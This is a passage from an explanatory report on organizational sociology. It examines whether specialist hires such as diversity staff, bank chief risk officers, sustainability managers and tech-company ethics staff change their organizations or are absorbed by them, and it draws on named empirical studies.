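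The center kept many of its founders' practices, but the therapists gave them a different meaning. Practices that had once expressed feminist principles now made sense to them as good care for clients. This change didn't require repealing any rules, so an observer who only checked whether the center followed its rules could have missed it.

Zilber's case shows professional background influencing an organization without any contest over rules or posts, through newcomers who brought their own idea of what the organization was for. It is not an example of recoupling, because it does not begin with a ceremonial policy. At Tilcsik's agency, the recruits' convictions happened to match the official policy. But a profession's standards can just as easily pull an organization away from the purpose of its policy, and the people inside may not notice because the procedure still looks familiar. Means-ends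 decoupling can arise this way without bad measures. Whether the change in Zilber's case was a loss depends on what one thinks a rape crisis center should do, and a survivor who received better counseling would have reason to think it was not.

### A job of one's own, or one more duty

Organizations that take on a new commitment can hire someone for it or add it to a current employee's duties. American colleges faced this choice when they set up recycling programs. In *Institutional Sources of Practice Variation* (2001), Michael Lounsbury compared colleges that created a full-time post of recycling coordinator with those that added the work to the duties of existing staff, usually in facilities or waste management. The full-time coordinators tended to be committed environmentalists who saw recycling as a cause, while the existing staff tended to see it as another task to manage.

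Lounsbury mainly wanted to explain why colleges chose one or the other, and he traces the difference partly to student activism. The Student Environmental Action Coalition, a national organization, supported campus groups that pressed their colleges for serious programs with proper staff. Committed coordinators were therefore partly a result of commitment that was already there. They still mattered, because students graduate and somebody has to keep the program going. But a comparison of recycling rates between the two kinds of college would not measure the effect of the coordinators alone.

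The best large-sample evidence on dedicated staff comes from a study of a different goal, bringing more women and Black Americans into management. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined federal data on the workforces of 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of which measures the employers had introduced and when. They could then compare each workplace with itself before and after a measure, so lasting differences between employers, such as industry or location, did not distort the result.

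They grouped the measures by how each was supposed to work. Some, such as diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity, were meant to reduce bias in managers' decisions. Mentoring and networking programs were meant to reduce the isolation of women and minority employees. Others made somebody responsible for results, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or full-time diversity staff.

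Making someone responsible for diversity brought the broadest gains. After employers appointed diversity staff, the odds that a manager was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man rose by roughly 10 to 15 percent for each group. The change in the share of jobs is smaller than these figures suggest. If white women held 20 percent of management jobs, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25, and a 12 percent rise would bring them to 0.28, or just under 22 percent of the jobs. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. Training and evaluations helped least, and the estimates for some groups were negative.

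This research measures the goal itself, the share of managers from each group, rather than whether the employer carried out its policy. An employer could train every manager as planned and see no change in that share, which would be a pure case of means-ends decoupling. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly also found that training, evaluations, mentoring and networking worked better where the employer had made someone responsible. A person accountable for the result has a reason to check whether the training works.

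It is less clear that the newcomers' background mattered much. The data cover whether an employer had diversity staff, but not where those people had trained or what they believed. Committees of existing managers, which need not include any new hires, did at least as well for women as specialist staff did. That supports the view that responsibility matters more than conviction, at least for tasks that ordinary managers already understand. Such committees might do worse at tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as dividing a budget by formula or judging whether a laboratory is safe.

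### When the person in charge changes

A pretense may end even without conviction. *Ceremonial implementation at overseas locations* (Fushimi, 2024) draws on interviews with 39 current and former staff of an Asian government's development agency who had worked in two of its overseas offices, one in Central Asia and one in South-East Europe. About half the staff in such offices are local employees who stay permanently. Headquarters sends the rest, including all the managers, for a few years at a time.

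Headquarters expected every office to follow the same procedures, including some that made little sense abroad. For instance, an office had to obtain a bank guarantee before paying a supplier in advance. In one host country hardly anyone used such guarantees, because banks set strict conditions for them. If an office could not get one, headquarters asked for a written reason, and might then find the reason insufficient. Offices complied with such demands only on the surface, and continued to do so because it satisfied headquarters and kept the work moving.

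Fushimi found that this arrangement could break down when conditions changed, for example when a new manager arrived who would not go along with it. The office then lost the protection the arrangement had given it. As in Tilcsik's agency, practice depended on who held the post. But these managers rotated on a fixed schedule, and nothing in the arrangement selected people who believed in the procedures. A manager who insisted on the rules would leave after a few years, and the next might restore the old workaround, perhaps on the advice of local staff who had seen several managers come and go.

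Fushimi also warns that ceremonial compliance isn't always harmful. When a rule fits badly, a workaround may be the more competent response, and a conscientious newcomer who ends it can leave the office unable to follow the rule or pay a supplier. The agency's Old Guard would have found this argument familiar. But the study covers only two offices of one organization, so it can't show how often the argument holds, and most of the people who judged the workarounds useful were using them.

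### Which organizations researchers write about

Most of these cases, like Tilcsik's agency, were probably published because something happened in them. A researcher who spends two years in a school and sees a new principal change nothing will find it hard to write an article about it.

The research on post-communist civil services is less exposed to this because it covered all eight post-communist countries that joined the EU in 2004, whether or not their reforms lasted. Three of the eight continued them. That is less encouraging than the case studies suggest, but the figure describes whole governments, and a country that lost its reform overall may still have an agency or two that kept it.

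Organizations also choose whom they hire, a problem that fairer selection of cases would not solve. A college under pressure from its students may appoint a committed recycling coordinator, but it might have recycled seriously without one. An employer that has decided to promote more women may appoint diversity staff because of that decision. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's method controls for whatever stays constant about an employer over thirty years, but not for a change in its leaders' attitudes in the same year as the appointment. The same problem could apply to the officials whom ministries chose for EU work, who were already better educated and spoke more languages when they started.

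The bias can also run the other way. An organization may appoint a specialist because it is doing badly, or to calm its critics, and a simple comparison will then make the specialist look useless or even harmful. This is a particular worry in finance, where banks gave risk officers more prominence after regulators and investors became alarmed.

It would help to have a case in which newcomers arrived regardless of whether the organization was ready for them, but government agencies don't hire statisticians at random. Tilcsik's agency comes closer than most because its retirement rule emptied the posts, though somebody at the agency still had to decide to give them to the economists.

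## Why did chief risk officers not make banks more cautious?

Tilcsik's economists waited ten years for decision-making posts. Around 2000, large American banks put risk specialists straight into senior posts as chief risk officers, who oversaw risk across the whole bank. The banks that did this took on more of the complex contracts that did so much damage in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 than other banks did. This is evidence against the idea that specialists fail mainly because they lack authority.

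### A new executive

A chief risk officer is responsible for risk across all of a bank's businesses, from home loans to currency trading. Many banks previously had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had little say in strategy. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78 percent of US banking assets at the end of 2007. In 1994, 40 percent had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, and by 2008 all did. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) pointed out that the post was on the rise just as the industry seemed to have suffered a widespread failure of risk management.

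Banks created the post partly to satisfy the government. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, required large companies to manage risk better and deal with fraud. The sociologist Kim Pernell says in an account from the University of Toronto that chief executives promoted their risk experts to show that they were complying and took risk seriously. But Sarbanes-Oxley can't be the whole explanation, because Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks strengthened their risk management most sharply in 2000, two years before the act. They suggest that banks were reacting to the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and to a 1999 law that let them enter more lines of business.

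Chief risk officers often had less power than their title suggests. In about half of the yearly records in which a bank had a chief risk officer, that person was not an executive officer of the company. The risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only about a quarter of the records.

### Which derivatives grew

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a debt. Futures and forwards, which fix the price of a later sale, are old and fairly simple. Newer kinds include credit derivatives, which let a bank pass the risk of a borrower's default to someone else, or take on that risk for a fee. Banks often arrange the newer contracts privately ("over the counter"). A bank that does so relies on the other party's ability to pay, and may be unable to exit the contract at a fair price.

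Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds (over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives) but no more likely to use futures and forwards. JP Morgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and by 2008 its credit derivatives, measured by the value of the underlying assets, had grown more than twentyfold. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also expanded rapidly after appointing chief risk officers.

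The JP Morgan figure is weak evidence, because the whole credit derivatives market was booming. The difference between old and new derivatives is stronger evidence, because a bank that was merely growing, or protecting itself more thoroughly against price changes, would probably have used more of both.

The trading plans may also have come before the appointment. A board that plans to move into complicated contracts has good reason to want a risk executive first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses had stronger risk management the following year. So part of the link may exist because derivatives trading led banks to appoint risk officers. Pernell and colleagues argue that the officers also encouraged the trading, and their explanation doesn't assume that anyone was careless.

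### What risk managers had learned to want

Risk managers first became important in banks in the 1980s, when they helped banks through a run of crises. They lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, as bank leaders worried less about catastrophe. In response, according to Pernell, they stopped promising to keep risk down and instead promised to raise profits by maximizing *risk-adjusted returns*.

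A risk-adjusted return compares a profit with the loss the bank might suffer in earning it, which makes it a sensible way to choose between two businesses. Suppose two trading desks each earn $10 million a year, but one could lose $100 million in a bad year and the other only $50 million. Their risk-adjusted returns are 10 and 20 percent, so the bank should move money to the second desk.

It also makes caution look wasteful. If a bank has enough capital to risk $500 million and is risking only $300 million, a manager who wants the best return for shareholders will see the other $200 million as unused, while one whose job is to prevent disaster will see it as a margin for error. In a research summary published by Newswise (2017), Pernell says that risk officers reduced these cushions because they thought the cushions did not serve shareholders. They saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up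 to the permitted limit.

Risk-adjusted returns can also hide a rare disaster. Banks often define a bad year's loss as the amount they would exceed in only one year out of a hundred. Imagine a contract that earns $5 million in 199 years out of 200 and loses $2 billion in the other. On average it loses about $5 million a year. But the disaster happens less often than one year in a hundred, so it doesn't count toward the bad year's loss, and the contract seems to earn $5 million a year at no risk. Insuring apparently safe debts can work in a similar way.

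The risk officers could have reached these decisions simply by trusting their measurements and believing that a competent risk manager uses all the risk a bank can bear. The University of Toronto's account compares their appointments to "giving the fire warden job to a pyromaniac", which is unfair because it implies that they enjoyed danger.

Chief risk officers' behavior surprised sociologists, who had found that compliance experts tend to exaggerate the threat of government sanctions because frightened employers give them bigger roles. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), the announcement of a talk by Frank Dobbin, one of Pernell's co-authors, describes how chief risk officers advertised their ability to comply with the law while taking their banks to the edge of what was safe. Dobbin (2016), in *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, adds that they wanted a lasting role in increasing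 shareholder value. They could probably gain more influence by helping their banks profit than by making them fear regulators.

Shareholders had some responsibility too. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more of their shares held by institutional investors, such as pension funds, were more exposed to extreme losses. A chief risk officer who tried to reduce risk at such a bank might have had to oppose its owners as well as its traders.

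### When someone else is in charge of risk

Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for people's tendency to feel freer to do something questionable after doing something good. Dobbin and his co-authors think organizations can behave similarly, which they call *organizational licensing*. A bank that has appointed a chief risk officer has visibly done the responsible thing, and its managers may take less care as a result.

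Before a bank appoints a chief risk officer, the head of a trading desk knows that nobody else is watching the desk's positions closely. Once a senior executive is put in charge of risk across the bank, the desk head reasonably assumes that someone better qualified is checking, spends less time on it and concentrates on profit. But the risk officer has hundreds of positions to watch and doesn't know each one as well as the desk head does. The bank can end up spending more on risk management while checking its trades less well.

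Organizational licensing doesn't depend on what the risk officer believes. Even the most cautious person in the industry could lead trading desks to relax simply by taking the job. The danger is probably greatest when the officer has a title but little power, because the desks relax and nobody can make up for it. Hiring someone with a better professional background might solve the problem of risk officers who chase returns, but it wouldn't stop other managers from relaxing. To prevent that, managers would have to remain responsible for the risks they take. Governance Intelligence reports that the investor Warren Buffett likewise told his company's shareholders that a chief executive "must not delegate risk control".

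Both explanations predict that banks' derivative holdings would rise, so data on those holdings can't show how much each contributed. Researchers would need to know how closely desk heads checked their own positions before and after their bank appointed a chief risk officer.

Appointing someone to a dedicated post doesn't always lead others to do less, since employers that appointed diversity staff made more progress on diversity. Few managers had probably been doing much about diversity beforehand, so they had little to stop doing. Trading managers were used to checking risks themselves, and could stop once a chief risk officer was appointed.

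### Banks with strong risk management did better

Ellul and Yerramilli looked beyond whether a bank had a chief risk officer. They scored each bank every year on six facts:

- whether it had the post
- whether the holder was an executive officer
- whether the holder was one of the five highest-paid executives
- how the holder's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance
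- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

They combined the answers into one index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was. They measured how risky a bank was by its *tail risk*, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7 percent.

Banks with a higher index had lower tail risk the following year. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with tail risk that was 5.4 percent lower in comparisons between banks, and 13.2 percent lower in comparisons of the same bank over time. On those estimates, the average fall on a bad day would have been about 4.4 or 4.1 percent, respectively, instead of 4.7. The difference is real, but it would not save a bank from a crisis. Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits during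 it.

Cautious banks might have chosen both strong risk management and safer business, and evidence from the 1998 crisis suggests that some did. The banks hit hardest in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade than other banks and did not improve it any faster, so a bank's attitude to risk seems to last.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the effect of risk management from that of a bank's attitude to risk. They predicted each bank's risk management index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, which should not depend on the bank's own attitude. Strong risk management still went with lower tail risk. Even so, they think both explanations are partly true and very hard to separate.

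A 2010 draft by Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk management traded fewer derivatives. In the later version, which accounts for the very largest banks trading far more than their size alone would suggest, they found no significant link between the pre-crisis risk management index and the amount of derivatives trading in 2007 and 2008. Strong risk management may have made banks safer without making them trade less.

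They also tested the risk officer's relative pay separately from the quality of the board's oversight. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were linked mainly to good board oversight, and higher profits mainly to a well-paid risk officer. This evidence is limited because neither measure alone was significantly linked to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. But it suggests that the board mattered as much as the risk officer.

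### To whom the officer reported

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 US banks, many of them much smaller. About one in eight had a chief risk officer on its executive board in 2006. Between July 2007 and December 2008, those banks' shares did not do detectably better than those of otherwise similar banks.

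For 85 of the larger banks, Aebi and colleagues also knew to whom the chief risk officer reported. Shares in these banks lost an average of 26 percent over the same period. Where the officer reported directly to the board of directors, shares did about 24 percentage points better than at comparable banks, and where the officer reported to the chief executive, they did about 28 points worse. Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest. A chief executive who wants the bank to grow may pay little attention to a subordinate who says it is growing too fast, but an officer who reports to the board can raise the concern there.

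These differences are large, but they come from very few banks. Seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could account for much of the result. Share prices are also an indirect measure of caution, since investors may have sold a bank's shares for reasons unrelated to its risk officer.

Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with better returns. By the study's estimates, a bank with a committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met more than about six times a year, and the median committee met four times. This is consistent with some of the committees being ceremonial.

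Experience in finance on boards did not help as reformers had hoped. Banks with more directors who had been executives at a bank or an insurer did worse in the crisis, although the link was significant in only some tests. Aebi and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but it fits Pernell's account of risk managers. Directors who had spent their careers in finance had presumably learned how much risk the industry regarded as normal.

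After the crisis, Congress required certain financial institutions to have independent risk committees on their boards. *CROs*, an article about chief risk officers, argues that such rules provide a sound structure but can't prescribe the constructive discussion between executives and directors that would prevent another failure.

### Having the post and having power

These studies seem to disagree about whether chief risk officers made banks safer, but they measured different things.

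| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | Whether the bank had a chief risk officer | Holdings of derivatives, 1995–2010 | More of the new, riskier kinds |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strength of risk management, including the board's oversight | Losses on the worst trading days, 1995–2010 | Smaller losses |
| Aebi and colleagues | Seat on the executive board | Share returns in the crisis | No significant link |
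| Aebi and colleagues | Reporting to the board or to the chief executive | Share returns in the crisis | Better with the board, worse with the chief executive |

These findings could all be true. Many banks may have created the post to satisfy regulators and then expanded their trading, while banks that also had an active, informed board kept the worst risks under control. Ellul and Yerramilli mention that banks may appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers", which would fit Meyer and Rowan's idea of a ceremonial hire.

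If risk officers did harm because they wanted higher returns, giving them more power should have made things worse, but Ellul and Yerramilli found the opposite. The board may be the important part of their index, since it could insist on caution whatever the officer wanted. Powerful officers may also have learned a more cautious idea of the job. We can't tell from the index, because it includes officers' rank and pay but not their beliefs.

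### Tools that managers came to rely on

*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) found that risk managers disagreed about what their job was. It draws on case studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others. At a bank Mikes calls Fraser Bank, risk managers were enthusiastic about numbers and kept extending their measurements to new kinds of risk, even after internal crises in which others questioned their methods. At Goethebank, risk managers were skeptical of numbers. They measured some risks but left others to experienced judgment, and described to senior managers how things might go wrong.

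The enthusiasts became a distinct group of experts with a measure of performance that others had to take seriously, but they had little to say about dangers that nobody could measure. The skeptics lacked the mystique of advanced mathematics, but they stayed close to the business managers, which helped them influence decisions.

In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes surveyed senior risk officers at 15 large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the crisis. Eight of them were heavily involved in strategy. Four had gained this influence by building models that their banks used in judging businesses and dividing capital. The other four relied on long experience of what could go wrong and on frequent visits to the people doing the work. One of the eight helped decide whether the bank should enter the Chinese market.

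Many of the officers felt that satisfying regulators got in the way of overseeing risk. Several of their modeling projects were necessary for compliance but did not help the bank understand the consequences of its decisions. Regulators could give the officers formal authority, but business managers listened to the officers only if they had something useful to say.

Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How do risk managers become influential?*, followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years. They describe experts competing for the attention of busy managers, who can get information from many sources. Some risk managers won that attention through personal connections. Others adopted tools for presenting risk and adapted them as they worked with decision makers, a practice the researchers call *toolmaking*. A manager who uses a risk report to plan the next quarter will notice if it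 shows a problem, and will probably ask the person who produced it.

Tilcsik's economists had a tool too, but the Old Guard did not rely on the formula to make decisions.

Building tools can make it harder for risk managers to restrain a company, because a tool becomes popular when it helps other managers do what they already want to do. The risk-adjusted return was very successful because traders could use it to decide which business to expand. It would have been harder to persuade them to use a tool that mostly identified business to stop, and a risk manager who depended on being useful would have had a reason to soften it.

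### The same title with a different idea of the job

A promise to manage risk is much less specific than the agency's formula was. A chief risk officer could sincerely keep that promise by taking as much risk as the rules allowed. Banks that appointed these officers did what regulators wanted but gained little of the safety regulators had hoped for, a pattern called means-ends decoupling. The vaguer a policy is, the more its meaning depends on what specialists have learned to regard as good work. The same applies to people hired to manage risk at AI developers.

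The crisis changed chief risk officers' behavior more than their beliefs. Pernell says they have largely turned away from the riskiest derivatives but still aim to maximize risk-adjusted returns. If she is right, they may take similar risks again with some other product whose dangers their models miss.

Canada would make a useful comparison because many of its banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives. When she discussed the study, Pernell did not know why. Canadian risk officers may have had a more cautious idea of their job, or chief executives and large investors may have restrained them. Recruiting different people could make a bank safer if the officers' own ideas made the difference, but if chief executives and investors did, the same officers would have behaved differently in New York.

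## What decides whether newcomers change an organization or are absorbed by it?

Tilcsik's economists spent years in junior posts and kept their belief in the formula, but many newcomers don't keep theirs. Some adopt their colleagues' view of the job, some give up and leave, and others hold on to their views in private but do the work their employer rewards. An organization can therefore employ many specialists without changing its practices.

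### How staff come to think alike

*Socialization* is the process by which newcomers learn an organization's ways of doing things and come to see them as normal. Most of it happens outside formal training. A new employee notices which reports the boss reads, which objections annoy people and what sort of person gets promoted, and adjusts. After two years, an objection the employee would once have raised may seem naive to them. Sometimes it was naive, because part of learning a job is learning which worries are unfounded. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a newcomer has learned something or given in.

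An organization can also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the best-known account of this in 1987 and called it *attraction-selection-attrition*. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave, so the people who remain become more and more similar. Schneider thought this could be dangerous, since staff who all think alike may be slow to notice that they need to change.

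Suppose a factory hires ten safety inspectors and its managers ignore most of their warnings. After three years, the five who worried most have left. A survey would then find that experienced inspectors worry less than new ones, even if none of them had become less worried over time. Researchers can tell whether people relaxed or the worried ones left only by following the same people from the start, including those who leave, and few studies do.

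Some evidence on the selection stage comes from research that the Strategic Management Society summarized in *New study suggests corporate culture thwarts efforts to hire innovative candidates*. Recruiters were 23 to 29 percent less likely to rank former startup founders as top candidates, but those who had thought seriously about starting a company themselves penalized the founders less. Former founders are a special group, but the pattern fits Schneider's account, which predicts that people with an unusual background have a better chance when the person choosing shares some of it.

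Socialization and selective exit also need different remedies. Better pay might keep the worried inspectors at the factory, but it wouldn't stop them from getting used to its practices. Regular contact with inspectors elsewhere might keep their standards high, but it would also show them which other factories were better places to work.

### Sustainability managers who tried to look neutral

Newcomers can drift from their purpose even when an outside movement helped create their posts. Augustine (2021), in *We're not like those crazy hippies*, used fieldwork, interviews and historical records to study how sustainability managers became an occupation in higher education. Outside groups had called on organizations to take up sustainability, but this general demand didn't specify the managers' tasks, so they had to work out for themselves what their job covered. Augustine calls the result *jurisdictional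 drift*, meaning that an occupation's tasks move away from what its outside supporters had in mind.

The managers drifted because they wanted to look neutral. They turned from the public politics behind their posts to the university's internal politics, and from values to standards. For instance, a manager who might once have argued that burning so much fuel was wrong could instead report the university's progress against a checklist, which offends nobody. Each such step probably made the manager easier to work with, and nobody had to order it.

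Exchanging values for standards can help. The agency's formula was a standard, and it gave the economists something definite to argue for. The exchange loses more when the goal is broad, because a standard will cover only the part of the goal that people can agree to measure.

Augustine also found that the managers later tried to bring their work partly back in line with their original mandate, but hid this. An observer who looked only at their official tasks might therefore have overestimated how thoroughly they had been absorbed. But a manager who hides a project's purpose can't openly recruit allies for it, and the next manager may not know why it exists. Tilcsik's economists avoided these problems by arguing for the formula openly.

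### Two Bolivian banks that hired differently

An employer can try to avoid the problem by hiring people who have no professional habits yet. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares two Bolivian microfinance organizations, Banco Solidario (BancoSol) and Caja Los Andes. Both aimed to make a profit from small loans to poor people who ran tiny businesses. They needed staff who cared about the borrowers and also insisted on repayment, but few people had training in both.

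BancoSol hired people with established professional identities, some from banking and some from social and development work, and expected them to combine their strengths. They split into two camps that distrusted each other's priorities. The conflict grew severe, and the bank's performance suffered. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with almost no work experience and trained them in its own way of lending. No comparable camps formed there, and Los Andes combined its commercial and social aims with much less trouble.

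Battilana and Dorado conclude that such organizations need a common identity that balances the two outlooks, and that hiring and socialization are the crucial early ways to create one. They add that these policies can reduce the tension only up to a point.

The comparison covers only two organizations, and BancoSol had other troubles. *Banco Solidario S.A* (2005), a Spanish-language business school case, attributes the decline in its performance by mid-2000 to both external and internal factors. The decline was temporary. *Banco Solidario S.A* (Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri, 2016) reports that five years after a new chief executive, Kurt Koenigsfest, took over in April 2000, BancoSol was the top Latin American bank specializing in services to microbusinesses. So hiring people with strong and opposed convictions harmed the bank but didn't ruin it.

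Los Andes succeeded with novices who learned what its managers taught them, and those managers sincerely wanted both profitable lending and help for the poor. Its success is therefore less encouraging for an organization with a ceremonial policy, where novices will learn just as readily that the policy is for show. BancoSol's experienced recruits were much harder to absorb, and the result was years of conflict.

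Tilcsik's economists were inexperienced but arrived already convinced. They were also a single group with one idea, and they disagreed only with the people who were about to retire. BancoSol's management, by contrast, had to settle a dispute between two sets of newcomers, each with a reasonable claim to represent the bank's purpose.

### The first ethics staff at technology companies

Technology companies provide the most detailed evidence of absorption. Around 2018, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 US presidential election, many began to appoint people to look after the ethics of their products. The main interview studies of these staff date from 2019 to 2024, so they describe an early stage of the work.

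For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. They call these people "ethics owners", because in corporate language the owner of a project is the person responsible for seeing it through. Most had strong technical backgrounds. This matters for arguments about newcomers because a computer scientist who becomes an ethics owner has largely the same training as the engineers whose work they are supposed to question.

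Metcalf and colleagues found three beliefs that shaped what ethics owners could do:

- *Meritocracy* is the belief that the industry's talented people can handle any task they are given, including ethics.
- *Technological solutionism* is the belief that social problems have technical solutions.
- *Market fundamentalism* is the belief that markets reward the best products, so a company can't afford ethics that costs it business.

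Ethics owners were supposed to bring outside criticism of these beliefs into the company, but they had to do so in terms their colleagues accepted. They therefore tended to produce checklists and software packages. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the commitment to ethics was "at risk of being absorbed within" the industry's older commitments.

A critic might object that a company should not sell facial recognition to the police at all. The ethics team can't easily turn that objection into a task for engineers, but it can measure whether the system makes more errors with some faces than others. Once the team has reduced the difference, the company can show that it acted, but it still hasn't answered the critic's objection. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), several people described real cases in which the right solution was not to use AI for the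 feature.

Procedures can also absorb people gradually. Metcalf and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion. Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures conscientiously and still came to treat repeated warning signs as normal. A newcomer who joins a review committee after it has approved forty small exceptions will find it hard to refuse the forty-first, since refusing would imply that the earlier decisions were wrong.

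### Launch dates and metrics

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Coworkers were generally friendly to the ethics staff and often said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and their companies judged them by whether products launched on schedule. One former employee summed up the usual response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

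Product teams often consulted ethics staff after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive. Early consultation went much better, but nobody had to consult them. A director at one large company told the researchers that he had never needed the fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

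Metrics made matters worse. Technology companies often choose a few "North Star" figures, such as revenue or monthly users, that everyone tries to raise, and promote staff for raising them. Ethics staff usually had no such figure. One doctoral student, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw such concrete evidence while he was there. When ethics staff introduced engineers to tools for measuring fairness, some asked whether they had to score 80 or 85 percent, and there was no agreed answer.

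The economists at Tilcsik's agency had an advantage because their formula gave every subsidiary a definite amount, so anyone could see how far the actual payment differed from it. An ethics team that says a product is unfair has to win an argument about what fairness means before it can show that the company is falling short.

Having a metric doesn't guarantee action. Ahlawat and colleagues, who interviewed people at eight companies between February and July 2023, describe a team that built a fairness measure into the system its company used to compare versions of a product. One participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Across the interviews, ethics staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring didn't get in anyone's way. An applied scientist whose team joined a major launch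 was told that the product would ship in three months whatever the team found.

### Reorganizations and personal risk

Staff who can't give orders depend on knowing the right people. Technology companies reorganize often, and each reorganization can break up relationships that ethics staff have spent months building. The intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three different bosses in three months and couldn't find out what the company had already tried. At Tilcsik's agency, retirement removed opponents of the formula and left its supporters in place. But a reorganization moves both allies and opponents, so ethics staff have to start persuading people again.

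Whole teams were also insecure. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the interviews and some after. One company laid off a senior full-time ethics employee, and a participant who was not paid for ethics work informally took over part of the job. Participants also reported that product teams that had once cooperated might stop when money was short.

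Ethics staff who spoke up also took a personal risk. Dave, as Ali and colleagues call him, had started the AI ethics work at his former company. He left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem near a launch, and he saw no protection for anyone who reported it. Others pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. One interviewee, a woman of color, observed that the people most committed to the work tended to come from marginalized groups, and participants thought these groups faced more of the pressure.

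This is a harsh form of the attrition Schneider describes. When raising problems is dangerous, the staff who raise the most run the most risk, and those who stay will on average be the ones who found it easier to keep quiet. Even a company that sincerely values its ethics team can lose the team's most persistent members this way if it doesn't protect them.

### What ethics staff learned to ask for

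The staff who stayed became good at presenting their concerns in acceptable terms. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product. This resembles the neutrality of Augustine's sustainability managers and has a similar drawback. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff stopped making requests they didn't expect to win. A manager who worked mainly on fairness said that if a change carried no legal risk and would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Some teams focused so much on legal compliance that they had few resources left for their earlier work, such as explaining to users how a system reached its results.

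Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants thought that their job was to supply accurate information and that product managers should make the decisions. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics for the sake of speed, but still agreed with this division of labor because a model also has to be useful and affordable. That may be a sensible view, or it may be what people come to believe after years without authority. The interviews can't show which, because nobody had asked the participants for their views at the time they were hired.

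Ethics staff had some successes, most of which depended on authority from elsewhere. At some companies, they introduced an optional product review, asked teams to take part, and later won senior leaders' backing to make it compulsory. Product teams then planned for it as they did for privacy and security checks. A company lawyer who said that the law required a change could override executives who disagreed. In a public crisis, ethics staff could act almost freely for a while, and some of what they built outlasted the crisis. One engineer's method for handling sensitive content in high-risk periods became the start of a broader project.

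The risk managers gained influence by building tools that executives came to rely on, whereas a compulsory review gives its staff a place in the decision even when their advice is unwelcome. The reviewers' role is close to a decision post, although in most of these companies the product team still made the final decision.

The interview studies may make absorption look more common than it is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so outsiders may never learn of an ethics team's clearest successes. Ali and colleagues do cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations nobody implemented. But the figure counts an auditor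 ignored once in ten years the same as one who is always ignored, so it is weak evidence of how often advice succeeds.

### How the work had changed by 2026

The position of these staff had improved by 2026, though less than their numbers and titles might suggest. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. ("Responsible AI" is now the usual name for this work.) They found that practitioners had become more aware of the issues, the work had become more professional and routine, and more companies used tools and guidelines for it. But practitioners still often lacked expertise, training and organizational support.

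The most important change is in who does responsible AI work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) summarizes research showing that self-motivated individuals drove much of it at first, while many practitioners now have it as a formal duty. A formal duty protects people better than a personal campaign does, and it remains when the person who started the work leaves. It may also bring in people for whom ethics is one more task, much as Lounsbury found when colleges gave recycling to their existing staff. The same summary lists resistance from leaders and pressure for profit and speed as continuing obstacles, so making the work a formal duty hadn't removed the conditions that wore down the early advocates.

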